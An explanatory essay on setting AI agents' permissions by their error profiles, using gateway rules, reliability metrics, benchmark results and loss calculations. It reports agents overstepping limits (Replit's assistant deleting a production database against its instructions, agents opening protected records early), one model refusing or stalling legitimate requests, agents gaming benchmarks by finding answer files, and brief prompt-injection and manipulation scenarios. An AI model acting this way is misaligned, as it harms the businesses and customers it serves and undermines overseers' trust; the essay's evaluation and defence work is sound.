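# Setting AI agents' permissions by how they fail, not by average accuracy

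## Agents, permissions and error profiles

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a language model combined with software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which can only answer questions, an agent can look up an order, move money or delete a file. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to set its permissions, which define what actions the software lets it take, on which resources, up to what limits, and with whose approval.

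Most evaluations of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, averaged over a test set. This measure counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as one failure each. An agent that is right 99% of the time may therefore be unsafe to trust with a database even where a less accurate one would be acceptable, depending on what each does when it goes wrong. Setting permissions by how an agent fails requires terms for describing first permissions and then failures.

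### How an agent acts

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines one as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. Anthropic lists four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files, websites and systems the agent can reach). The same model can reach different data on a company network than on a personal phone, and the stakes differ too.

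An online shop might use an agent for customer service, with permission to read orders, send replies, issue refunds and edit the customer database. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the model produces a structured request to look up the order. The surrounding software runs the lookup and returns the order to the model as text. The model then requests a $40 refund, a reply to the customer, and perhaps a correction to an out-of-date address. Each of these requests is a tool call. The model never accesses the payment system or the database directly, so permissions can be applied after it makes a request and before the software carries it out.

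### How the system enforces permissions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks everything by default. The gateway checks the tool, its arguments and the user's identity against a set of written rules, then allows or refuses the call. It always gives the same answer to identical requests, but nobody can guarantee that the model will do so.

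AWS's example is a retailer's customer-service agent. One rule permits refunds under $500. Another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and a prohibition overrides a permission regardless of the order of the rules. The model supplies some of the facts these rules test, such as the refund amount, and could get them wrong. Other facts, such as a customer's membership tier, come from the login token, which the model cannot alter. If the rules would always refuse a tool, the gateway can also leave it off the list of tools the model sees.

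The ideas behind this date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including complete mediation (check every access to every object) and fail-safe defaults (refuse unless a rule allows). They favor fail-safe defaults because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to refuse people, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let them in, and normal use may never expose it. A small error in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* supports their argument. The document gives the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for an amount below 500, so the rule would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which is annoying but harmless.

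An instruction to the model is not a permission in this sense. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe how the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, its attempt would have failed with an error message. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however capable the agent becomes.

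External enforcement covers only the calls that pass through the gateway, and it checks whether an action is allowed, not whether it is right. It would still allow the $40 refund if the kettle was never cracked.

### The parts of a permission

The permission "may issue refunds" is too coarse to be useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, breaks a tool call into the chain of people and programs behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegation, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. Five of these parts matter most for setting an agent's rights.

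A permission specifies which types of action an agent may take, with reading, writing and deleting treated as separate rights. It also specifies which resources the agent may act on, such as one customer's orders or every customer's. Limits on money and rate cap how much the agent can do per action and per day. An approval setting determines whether a person must agree beforehand; Anthropic's products, for instance, offer "always allow", "needs approval" and "block" for each action. Finally, a permission has a duration, which is easy to forget.

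The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, shows the risk of letting a permission last too long. In its scenario, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component can then call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time, and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

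Limits on an agent's total effect are harder to enforce than limits on single actions. A rule that caps each refund at $500 still allows a hundred refunds of $400. Surapani and colleagues name bounds on such accumulated effects as one of the two main unsolved gaps in the field. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write their rules, deliberately leaves out stateful operations, so a rule cannot keep a tally of earlier refunds and another component has to do it.

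Each of the shop agent's four rights is therefore a range. The invented figures below illustrate how wide these ranges can be.

| Right | A narrow grant | A broad grant |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | The order under discussion, until the conversation closes | Every order the shop has ever taken, permanently |
| Send replies | Drafts, which a clerk checks and sends | Any text to any address, with no check |
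| Issue refunds | Up to $50 per order and $500 a day; a clerk approves anything more | Any amount on any order, with no daily total |
| Edit the customer database | Correct the address of the customer who is writing, keeping the old one on file | Change or delete any record, including in bulk |

### Capability, permission and autonomy

People often confuse permission with capability and autonomy. Capability is what an agent can do when nothing stops it. Autonomy is how much it does between human checks.

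Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, draw the line between capability and permission more finely. They distinguish competence (what the agent can work out or plan), affordance (which actions the harness makes it possible to express) and authority (which effects the surrounding system will permit). A shop agent might be perfectly competent to restructure the customer database, and have a tool for running database commands, and still lack the authority to run any that write. Upgrading the model changes the first of these and leaves the third where it was. (Readers who go to the older security literature should know that "capability" means something else there. Saltzer and Schroeder use it for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access, which is close to a permission.)

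Autonomy is also a design choice, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues. The paper sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, with a great deal of autonomy and almost no power, while an agent with dozens of tools may stop to ask before using each one. Permission and autonomy overlap, because a rule that a clerk must approve refunds is part of an agent's permissions and also lowers its autonomy. But autonomy also depends on how often the agent stops to ask when no rule requires it, and on whether anyone is watching.

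Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code, its programming agent, provide some evidence that autonomy and capability change separately. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and the ambition of their projects contributed to it. Anthropic concedes that stretch length is an imperfect measure, since a better model may finish sooner.

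### Least privilege

The standard rule for setting permissions is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. Similarly, the shop's agent needs to see the order of the customer who is writing, but doesn't need to list everyone's orders.

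Companies gave human staff permissions by role, which is less precise than giving them by task, because nobody could reissue an employee's access rights for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* reports that this is feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends scoping permissions to the current task as general practice and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. However, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that the authority a system estimates for a task may be too narrow or too broad, and that agents often pick an over-privileged tool when one with fewer privileges would do.

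Parisel (2026) raises a deeper objection in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. Permissions that look harmless one at a time can combine, within an agent or across several. Suppose the shop also has a warehouse agent that ships parcels to whatever address the customer database holds. The customer-service agent, which can correct addresses, can then also redirect goods, but a review of its own permissions wouldn't show this. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can write what other agents read, and counting those indirect effects as part of each agent's reach. The map shows where problems could spread, but not whether they will.

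Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its assigned job requires. If the job is to merge duplicate customer records, those permissions include deleting records. Granting only those permissions satisfies the principle whether the agent deletes the wrong record once in a million merges or once in ten. Whether the agent should have the job at all is a separate judgement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address it separately, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks as well as to apply strict least privilege. An agent that pays refunds and edits customer records does not seem to fit that advice. A shop that still wants one needs a more precise test than "low-risk".

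### Error profiles

An error profile is a description of an agent's failures. It has six parts:

- Frequency is how often the agent fails at a given kind of task.
- Severity is how much harm one failure does, including whether anyone can undo it.
- Kind is the sort of failure it is, such as a botched step, a wrong plan, or overreach, where the agent does more than it was authorised to do while pursuing its user's task.
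- Correlation is the extent to which failures of several agents, runs or models coincide more often than independent failures would.
- Susceptibility to manipulation is how easily an outsider can cause a failure, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads.
- The chance of being caught is the likelihood that a reviewer, human or automatic, stops a harmful action before it takes effect.

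The closest research to this approach is by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures of reliability and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They score how often an agent breaks a constraint separately from how bad the breaches are, and they keep both out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They cover natural variation and incidental faults but not deliberate attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong figure for their combined reliability.

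An error profile describes an agent in a particular setting. The severity of an error depends partly on the task, whichever agent performs it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which is not. Pan and colleagues add that evidence about reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that a change to the model, prompt, policy or tools calls for retesting the parts it affects. So the shop cannot rely on a profile measured on somebody else's refund agent.

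The shop has to decide whether to cap refunds at $50 or $500, and whether a clerk should read each reply before it goes out. Those choices depend on what the agent gets wrong, and probably on different things for different rights. A refund cap might depend mostly on whether customers can talk the agent into paying, and the right to edit records on how bad its worst edit could be. If so, a single accuracy figure could settle neither. A security engineer might object that how the agent fails shouldn't matter. AWS advises treating the model as an untrusted actor, and Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. That is a good reason to put the checks outside the model, but the shop would still have to choose the limits. The question is which feature of the agent's failures each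 of the four rights should depend on.

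## Why equal accuracy can justify unequal permissions

If accuracy could settle what an agent may do, nobody would need an error profile. The argument that it cannot has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A permission determines which of an agent's errors can do harm.
2. The amount of harm depends on how severe the errors are, whether they coincide, and who chooses the inputs that cause them.
3. Average accuracy fixes none of these.
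4. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine which permissions an agent should have.

The premise about permissions is the least controversial, since a command that the gateway refuses can do no damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and delegated tokens set how far its mistakes can reach. It cites a practitioner's account of a year of deployments inside one organisation, where broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. But overly narrow permissions in those deployments left agents reasoning from incomplete information, so removing permissions can cause errors as well as contain them. The book recommends deciding read and write access separately, with read-only access as the default.

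The severity of failures is the clearest example of what accuracy doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

It also matters whether errors happen at the same time. A shop whose agent pays 50 wrong refunds over a year can deal with each one as it turns up. If a change to the price list causes every copy of the agent to make mistakes at once, 50 wrong refunds might go out in an afternoon, before anyone notices, even though accuracy for the year would be the same.

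A test set contains a fixed mix of tasks, but customers can send a different mix. Suppose an agent wrongly pays one refund request in a hundred. A customer who finds wording that triggers the error can use it every time, and the agent's accuracy on that customer's requests is then zero.

### Two agents and a database

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Agent A completes 95% of its tasks correctly, and each error costs $10 to fix. Agent B completes 99% correctly. Nearly all of its errors also cost $10, but in one task out of 10,000 it corrupts the customer database, which costs $100,000. The two should be compared by expected loss, which is found by multiplying each possible failure's probability by its cost and adding the results.

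Over 1,000 tasks, A makes 50 errors and loses $500. B makes 10 errors. On average, 9.9 of these are ordinary errors, which cost $99 in total, and 0.1 are corruptions, which add $10,000. B makes a fifth as many errors as A, but its expected loss is $10,099, about twenty times A's.

If neither agent can write to the database, then when B occasionally tries a write that would corrupt it, the result is an error message that costs perhaps the usual $10 to sort out. B's expected loss falls to $100. A's stays at $500 because none of its errors involved the database, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

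| Agent | Accuracy | Expected loss per 1,000 tasks with database access | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | $500 | $500 |
| B | 99% | $10,099 | $100 |
| C | 99% | $100 | $100 |

Agent C is as accurate as B, but its errors never cost more than $10. The shop could reasonably let C, but not B, write to the database, a difference that their accuracy figures would not explain.

The result does not depend much on the invented numbers. With database access, B costs more than A unless corruptions are rarer than about one in 250,000 tasks. A good backup would help, but it would have to cut the cost of a corruption from $100,000 to about $4,000 for B to match A's expected loss. Eliminating every ordinary error would raise B's accuracy to 99.99% but reduce its expected loss only from $10,099 to $10,000.

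Expected loss leaves out the benefits of access, and an agent that can edit records presumably gets more done. Database access adds about $10 of expected loss per task for B, so the shop should grant it only if it is worth more than that. For A, any benefit would be enough. Expected loss also treats one loss of $100,000 the same as 10,000 losses of $10. A shop that could be bankrupted by a single case of data corruption might prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

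### Measuring what accuracy leaves out

The example shows that similar accuracy can go with very different failures. Whether real agents differ in this way is an empirical question, and Rabanser and colleagues' study of 15 models offers some of the most detailed evidence. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
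- Robustness is whether its performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its results.
- Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much harm follows.

Each dimension has several measures, all scored from 0 to 1. Robustness, for instance, is accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Four of the measures matter most for permissions.

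| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | The average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, taken over bands of similar confidence and weighted by the number of tasks in each |
| Discrimination | Out of all pairs of one success and one failure, the share in which the agent was more confident about the success |
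| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations) |

Take two agents that are both 60% accurate. One succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so p is 0.6 and its outcome consistency is 0.04. The other always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, and it scores 1. The shop could find the tasks that defeat the consistent agent and give them to a clerk. It can't do that with the other agent, which might fail on anything. (An early version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page, explains the correction, and older published figures for this measure are not comparable.)

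Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, while discrimination measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of its code reviews and gets 55% of them right, the gap is 35 percentage points and its calibration is 0.65. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, if ties count half, as they do in Princeton University's *Methodology*. Discrimination is the measure to look at if an agent's confidence will determine when it asks a clerk for help.

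An AI judge labels each safety violation low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in a task counts. Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening in safety as breaching a hard constraint, and they leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. This makes sense because if safety were a fourth equal part of the score, an agent whose safety fell from 1.00 to 0.90 would lose only 0.025 overall, and a modest gain in consistency would offset the loss.

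However, the safety score is also an average, and it can mislead in the same way. Suppose the judge labels every $10 error a low-severity violation and the database corruption a high-severity one. Agent A then scores 0.988 and agent B scores 0.997, so B looks safer even with database access. This happens because the score counts a high-severity violation four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas in the example it costs 10,000 times as much. A shop could keep the formula and put in its own costs, but then it would be calculating expected loss.

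### What Rabanser and colleagues found

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent changes airline bookings and issues refunds. The agent passes a task if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

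Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting where the provider allowed it. The team also rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the violations from records of what the agents did.

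Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed on repeat attempts at tasks they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was merely reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so some models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they will fail. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds.

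Agents with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how often and how severely they break constraints. Three agents on the Princeton University tracker have accuracies between 79.0% and 80.0%, but they broke a constraint in about 6%, 3% and 1% of tasks, with average severities of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.12. The study measures risk as frequency times severity. By that measure, the worst agent is more than ten times as risky as the best, although rounding and small numbers of violations make the exact ratio uncertain.

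The agent with the fewest violations is also the most accurate of the fifteen, but its discrimination is 0.54, tied for the lowest. The shop might let this agent do more on its own than the others, but not rely on it to recognise the cases it should hand over.

### Repeating easy questions

In these experiments the model works through tools and a harness, so the surrounding software may cause some of the inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, tested models without tools. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Those in a family require the same skill and differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

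Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. From the results they calculated the usual single-try accuracy and a stricter measure, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each (16 correct answers out of 16). The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

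Some drop is inevitable, since any chance of failure compounds over sixteen attempts. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The best models do better than this because some of their failures repeat on the same question rather than spreading across families. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it failed only sometimes. A rule can keep an agent away from a task it always gets wrong, but occasional failures on tasks it usually gets right need some other protection, such as a limit on the damage or a check on each action.

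Small differences in accuracy also became large ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. A model can also do much better on some kinds of task than on others, which a single score doesn't show. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 93% on the strict measure for families involving mathematics and rule-following, but 48% for those that depended on looking at an image. If the shop's agent used this model, the shop could probably trust it more to add up an order than to judge from a photograph whether a kettle was cracked.

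In the study, models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question within a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. Nobody could have predicted these shared failures from the models' individual averages.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether a person could get sixteen out of sixteen. The benchmark also covers only single answers, not actions, so it doesn't measure how severe failures would be.

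### Equal scores and opposite failures

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) provides the closest real parallel to agents A and B. It tests whether office agents respect limits on what the person making a request is entitled to. Each of its 100 tasks has two versions with the same request, such as paying an invoice to a new recipient. The request is authorised in only one version, and the agent has to look up the deciding fact in a company record. An agent passes only if it completes the authorised request and does no harm in the unauthorised version. In 42 of the tasks, merely opening a protected record too early counts as harm.

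GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of the tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, a statistical tie, but they failed in almost opposite ways. Neon never made a forbidden payment or took any other consequential forbidden action, but in 34.3% of the unauthorised versions it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Astra did harm of any kind in only 7.7% of those versions, but it explicitly refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. On the 58 tasks where reading was unrestricted, Neon passed 94.8% and Astra 50.9%. On the 42 where it was restricted, Neon passed 10.3% and Astra 72.2%.

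Suppose software outside the agent withheld protected records until the necessary check had succeeded. Zhao and Lin also scored every run without counting premature reading as a failure, which gives a rough estimate of the effect. Scored this way, Neon passes 92.7% of the tasks and Astra 64.8%. As with agents A and B, removing one permission makes the worse agent the better choice. The estimate assumes that Neon would carry on sensibly after a refusal, which seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

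Zhao and Lin chose and adjusted some of the tasks after seeing how models performed, so they treat these results as descriptive. They fixed a second, smaller set of tasks in advance and used it to test why agents read too early. On the 12 tasks in that set that restricted reading, four models had pass rates between 30.6% and 86.1%. When the instructions included a short checklist of the conditions to confirm, without saying whether those conditions held, all four passed at least 97%. A few added lines of instruction can evidently change an error profile a great deal. The checklist is an easy improvement for the shop, and its effect supports Pan and colleagues' advice to retest after such changes.

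Other studies have also found that agents differ in the kinds of rules they break. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), the model GLM-5 violated numeric rules in 2.7% of cases and privacy rules in 41.7%, so it might be a reasonable choice for applying a refund limit but a poor one for handling customer records. *CoSec* (2026) examines agents whose authorisation changes partway through their work, and finds that agents with similar overall violation rates can make different errors. Two of its configurations combined a GLM model with different harnesses. With one harness, 21 of 50 classified failures came from trusting restricted material because its source was familiar, while with the other, 23 of 72 came from continuing earlier work after the authorisation had changed. The harness therefore also seems to affect which errors an agent makes.

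### Whether accuracy is a good enough proxy

A shop owner could accept that accuracy doesn't determine how an agent fails and still use it as a shortcut, reasoning that better agents tend to be better at everything. There is evidence for this. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, the most capable model from each company had that company's highest compliance score. For the fifteen agents on the Princeton University tracker, the correlation between their ranking by accuracy and their ranking by how rarely they broke a rule is about 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. *LPS-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that among agents that operate computers over long tasks, stronger models are generally safer, although capability alone doesn't ensure safety.

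But the same tracker shows a much weaker link between accuracy and severity. The correlation between accuracy and the mildness of an agent's violations is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with fifteen agents. Accuracy seems to be a fair guide to how often an agent breaks rules but a poor guide to how serious its violations are. In the example of the two agents, the rare severe error accounted for nearly all of the loss. However, the best agents committed few violations, so each of their severity scores is based on only a handful of cases.

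The association is also not universal. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, the most capable model scored 51.3 on safety while two less capable ones scored about 59. The paper suggests, plausibly, that capable agents leak or damage more because they gather more information and change more files in pursuit of the user's goal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller and larger models under pressure to meet a performance target. The larger model was safer in one family and less safe in another.

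*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Models with higher scores on tests of knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

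In the same data, two models with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how well they resisted manipulation, which matters when other people can choose an agent's inputs. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-nano scored 50.0% and 50.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Of the manipulation attempts that produced a usable response, Llama resisted 31% and GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94%. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPQA measures knowledge rather than success at an agent's tasks.

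Accuracy therefore seems useful as a first filter. The tracker's least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and broke a rule in a third of them, so a shop doesn't need a detailed profile to decide that it shouldn't handle refunds. Accuracy helps much less in choosing among the good agents, which are the ones a shop would consider.

These distinctions may still matter when agents become much more accurate, because the accuracy an agent needs depends on what its remaining errors can affect. Rabanser and colleagues concede that the distinctions would not matter for an agent that never fails. *New Paper*, an essay about the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, suggests that for high-stakes autonomous work they stop mattering somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The three doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. For some permissions, even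 99.999% would be too low. An agent that was right 99.999% of the time, and whose only error was to corrupt the shop's database, would have an expected loss of $1,000 per 1,000 tasks, twice that of agent A, which is wrong one time in twenty.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

The benchmarks behind these findings are small. τ-bench has 26 tasks, so each is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy, and rare failures may not show up at all. Rabanser and colleagues' basic protocol gave each agent 955 attempts across the two benchmarks. An agent that corrupted a database once in 10,000 tasks would have had about a 9% chance of doing so during those attempts, so the tests would probably not have distinguished agent B from agent C. A good profile on a public benchmark is therefore weak grounds for letting an agent delete records, although the small samples don't make accuracy a better guide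 to permissions.

GPT-4o, the judge, may also have mislabelled some behaviour. It is older than most of the models it assessed, and a mistaken label could make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and would like to add human checks. Zhao and Lin avoided the problem by using ordinary software to check the log of every action against fixed conditions. They also found agents with the same score that failed in very different ways, so that general finding doesn't seem to be a product of AI judging. The severity labels are more doubtful, because deciding how bad a violation is takes more judgement than deciding whether it happened.

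Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can also game a profile by improving the scores without fixing the underlying failures. For example, an agent can score well on outcome consistency by failing every time, and the tracker's least accurate agent has the fifth-highest score on that measure. An agent that refuses every request would have perfect compliance. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690 on its main score, which is higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

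Accuracy scores can be gamed in the same way. The Princeton team audited their GAIA software and found that agents could find the correct answers in an accessible file, and that many had visited websites hosting copies of the benchmark.

Scoring a virtue together with the work it might get in the way of guards against the crude tricks. Zhao and Lin's paired tasks do this, since an agent that always refuses fails the authorised version and one that always complies fails the other. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, which helps against developers who train for the test. A shop can do both with its own past cases if it counts the legitimate refunds an agent pays as well as the false claims it turns down, and doesn't give the cases to the supplier.

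## Rare catastrophic errors and frequent small ones

If the shop gives Agent B 1,000 tasks a month, it will lose about $100 in most months and $100,000 or more in the others. B's expected loss of $10,099 per 1,000 tasks is an average over these months, and the shop would never lose that amount in any one of them. To see how the months differ, the shop needs the loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible monthly total.

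### Good months and bad months

B has a 99.99% chance of getting through one task without corrupting the database. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tasks is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90.5%. It corrupts the database once in about 9% of months and more than once in about 0.5%. (These calculations assume that errors are independent of each other. If they cluster, the worst months will be worse.)

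B therefore looks better than A in nine months out of ten. A six-month trial has a 55% chance of ending without a corruption. In that case, the shop would have lost about $100 a month with B and $500 with A, and might understandably conclude that B is safer.

A quantile is one way to describe the bad months. The 95% quantile, known in finance as value at risk, is the lowest amount that covers the loss in at least 95% of months. A makes 50 errors in an average month, with a standard deviation of about 7, and its 95% quantile is 62 errors, or $620. B's is about $100,100. But slightly more than 90% of B's months have no corruption, so its 90% quantile is only about $190, and a shop that looked only at that figure would miss the risk of corruption.

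*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes two faults of value at risk. It does not measure how large the losses beyond the quantile are, and its value for two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate values. Suppose a company owns two shops that each use B. The 90% quantile is $190 for each shop, but the chance that neither shop has a corruption is only 82%, so the 90% quantile for the company is about $100,200.

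CVaR, the average loss in the worst share of months, has neither fault. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual shares. For B, imagine 10,000 months, of which the worst 5% are 500 months:

- About 47 of them have two or more corruptions, which cost $203,000 on average.
- The other 453 have one corruption, which costs $100,000.
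- The average over all 500 is about $109,700. Ordinary errors add roughly another $100, for a total of about $109,800.

The worst 5% of A's months have about 65 errors on average, so A's CVaR is about $650.

The calculation for B uses only half of the 905 or so months with exactly one corruption. These months are tied, and Acerbi and Tasche count just enough of them to make up exactly 5%. Averaging all the months with a corruption would give about $105,000, and averaging only those with more than one would give $203,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided the question of how to divide ties by assuming that loss distributions have no jumps, but B's distribution jumps from about $200 to $100,000.

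| Agent | Expected monthly loss | 95% quantile | Average of the worst 5% of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $620 | $650 |
| B | $10,099 | $100,100 | $109,800 |
| C | $100 | $150 | $170 |

CVaR at the 5% level gives each dollar lost in the worst 5% of months 20 times the weight it has in expected loss, and leaves out the other months. It therefore can't replace expected loss. An agent that lost exactly $600 every month would have a lower CVaR than A but cost the shop more on average.

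### When the average is enough

A risk-neutral person compares agents by expected loss alone. The main argument for this is that a business makes many decisions, and choosing the lower expected loss each time will almost certainly leave it better off in total. Giving extra weight to the tail costs money. Suppose one agent costs $2,000 every month, while another costs $100 but has a 1% chance each month of losing a further $40,000. The riskier agent has an expected loss of $500 and a CVaR of $8,100. A shop that chose by CVaR would take the steady agent. Over 100 months, it would pay $150,000 more on average to avoid what would typically be a single $40,000 loss.

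Pooling strengthens the argument. A company with 1,000 shops using B would see about 100 corruptions a month, and its worst 5% of months would cost about $12,200 per shop, compared with $109,800 for a shop on its own. An insurer could offer a single shop similar protection for a premium somewhat above the expected loss. But this depends on the shops' corruptions being independent, which is doubtful if they all use the same model. Even with insurance, B wouldn't be a good choice, because the premium would far exceed the $500 that A costs.

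Expected loss is enough for many small losses that the shop can insure or reverse, but not for a loss that could end the business. B has a 70% chance of corrupting the database at least once in a year. If the shop has $80,000 in reserve, the first corruption bankrupts it, so it never reaches the good months that were supposed to offset the loss.

A second problem is that nobody knows B's corruption rate exactly. If it were one in 2,000 tasks instead of one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about $50,000 a month. An error in A's estimated rate would show up within a month or two, but one in B's could go unnoticed until the database was lost. The size of the loss may be uncertain too. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a toy model in which losses jump once an AI system crosses a threshold and have no natural upper limit, which would make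 past losses a poor guide to future ones.

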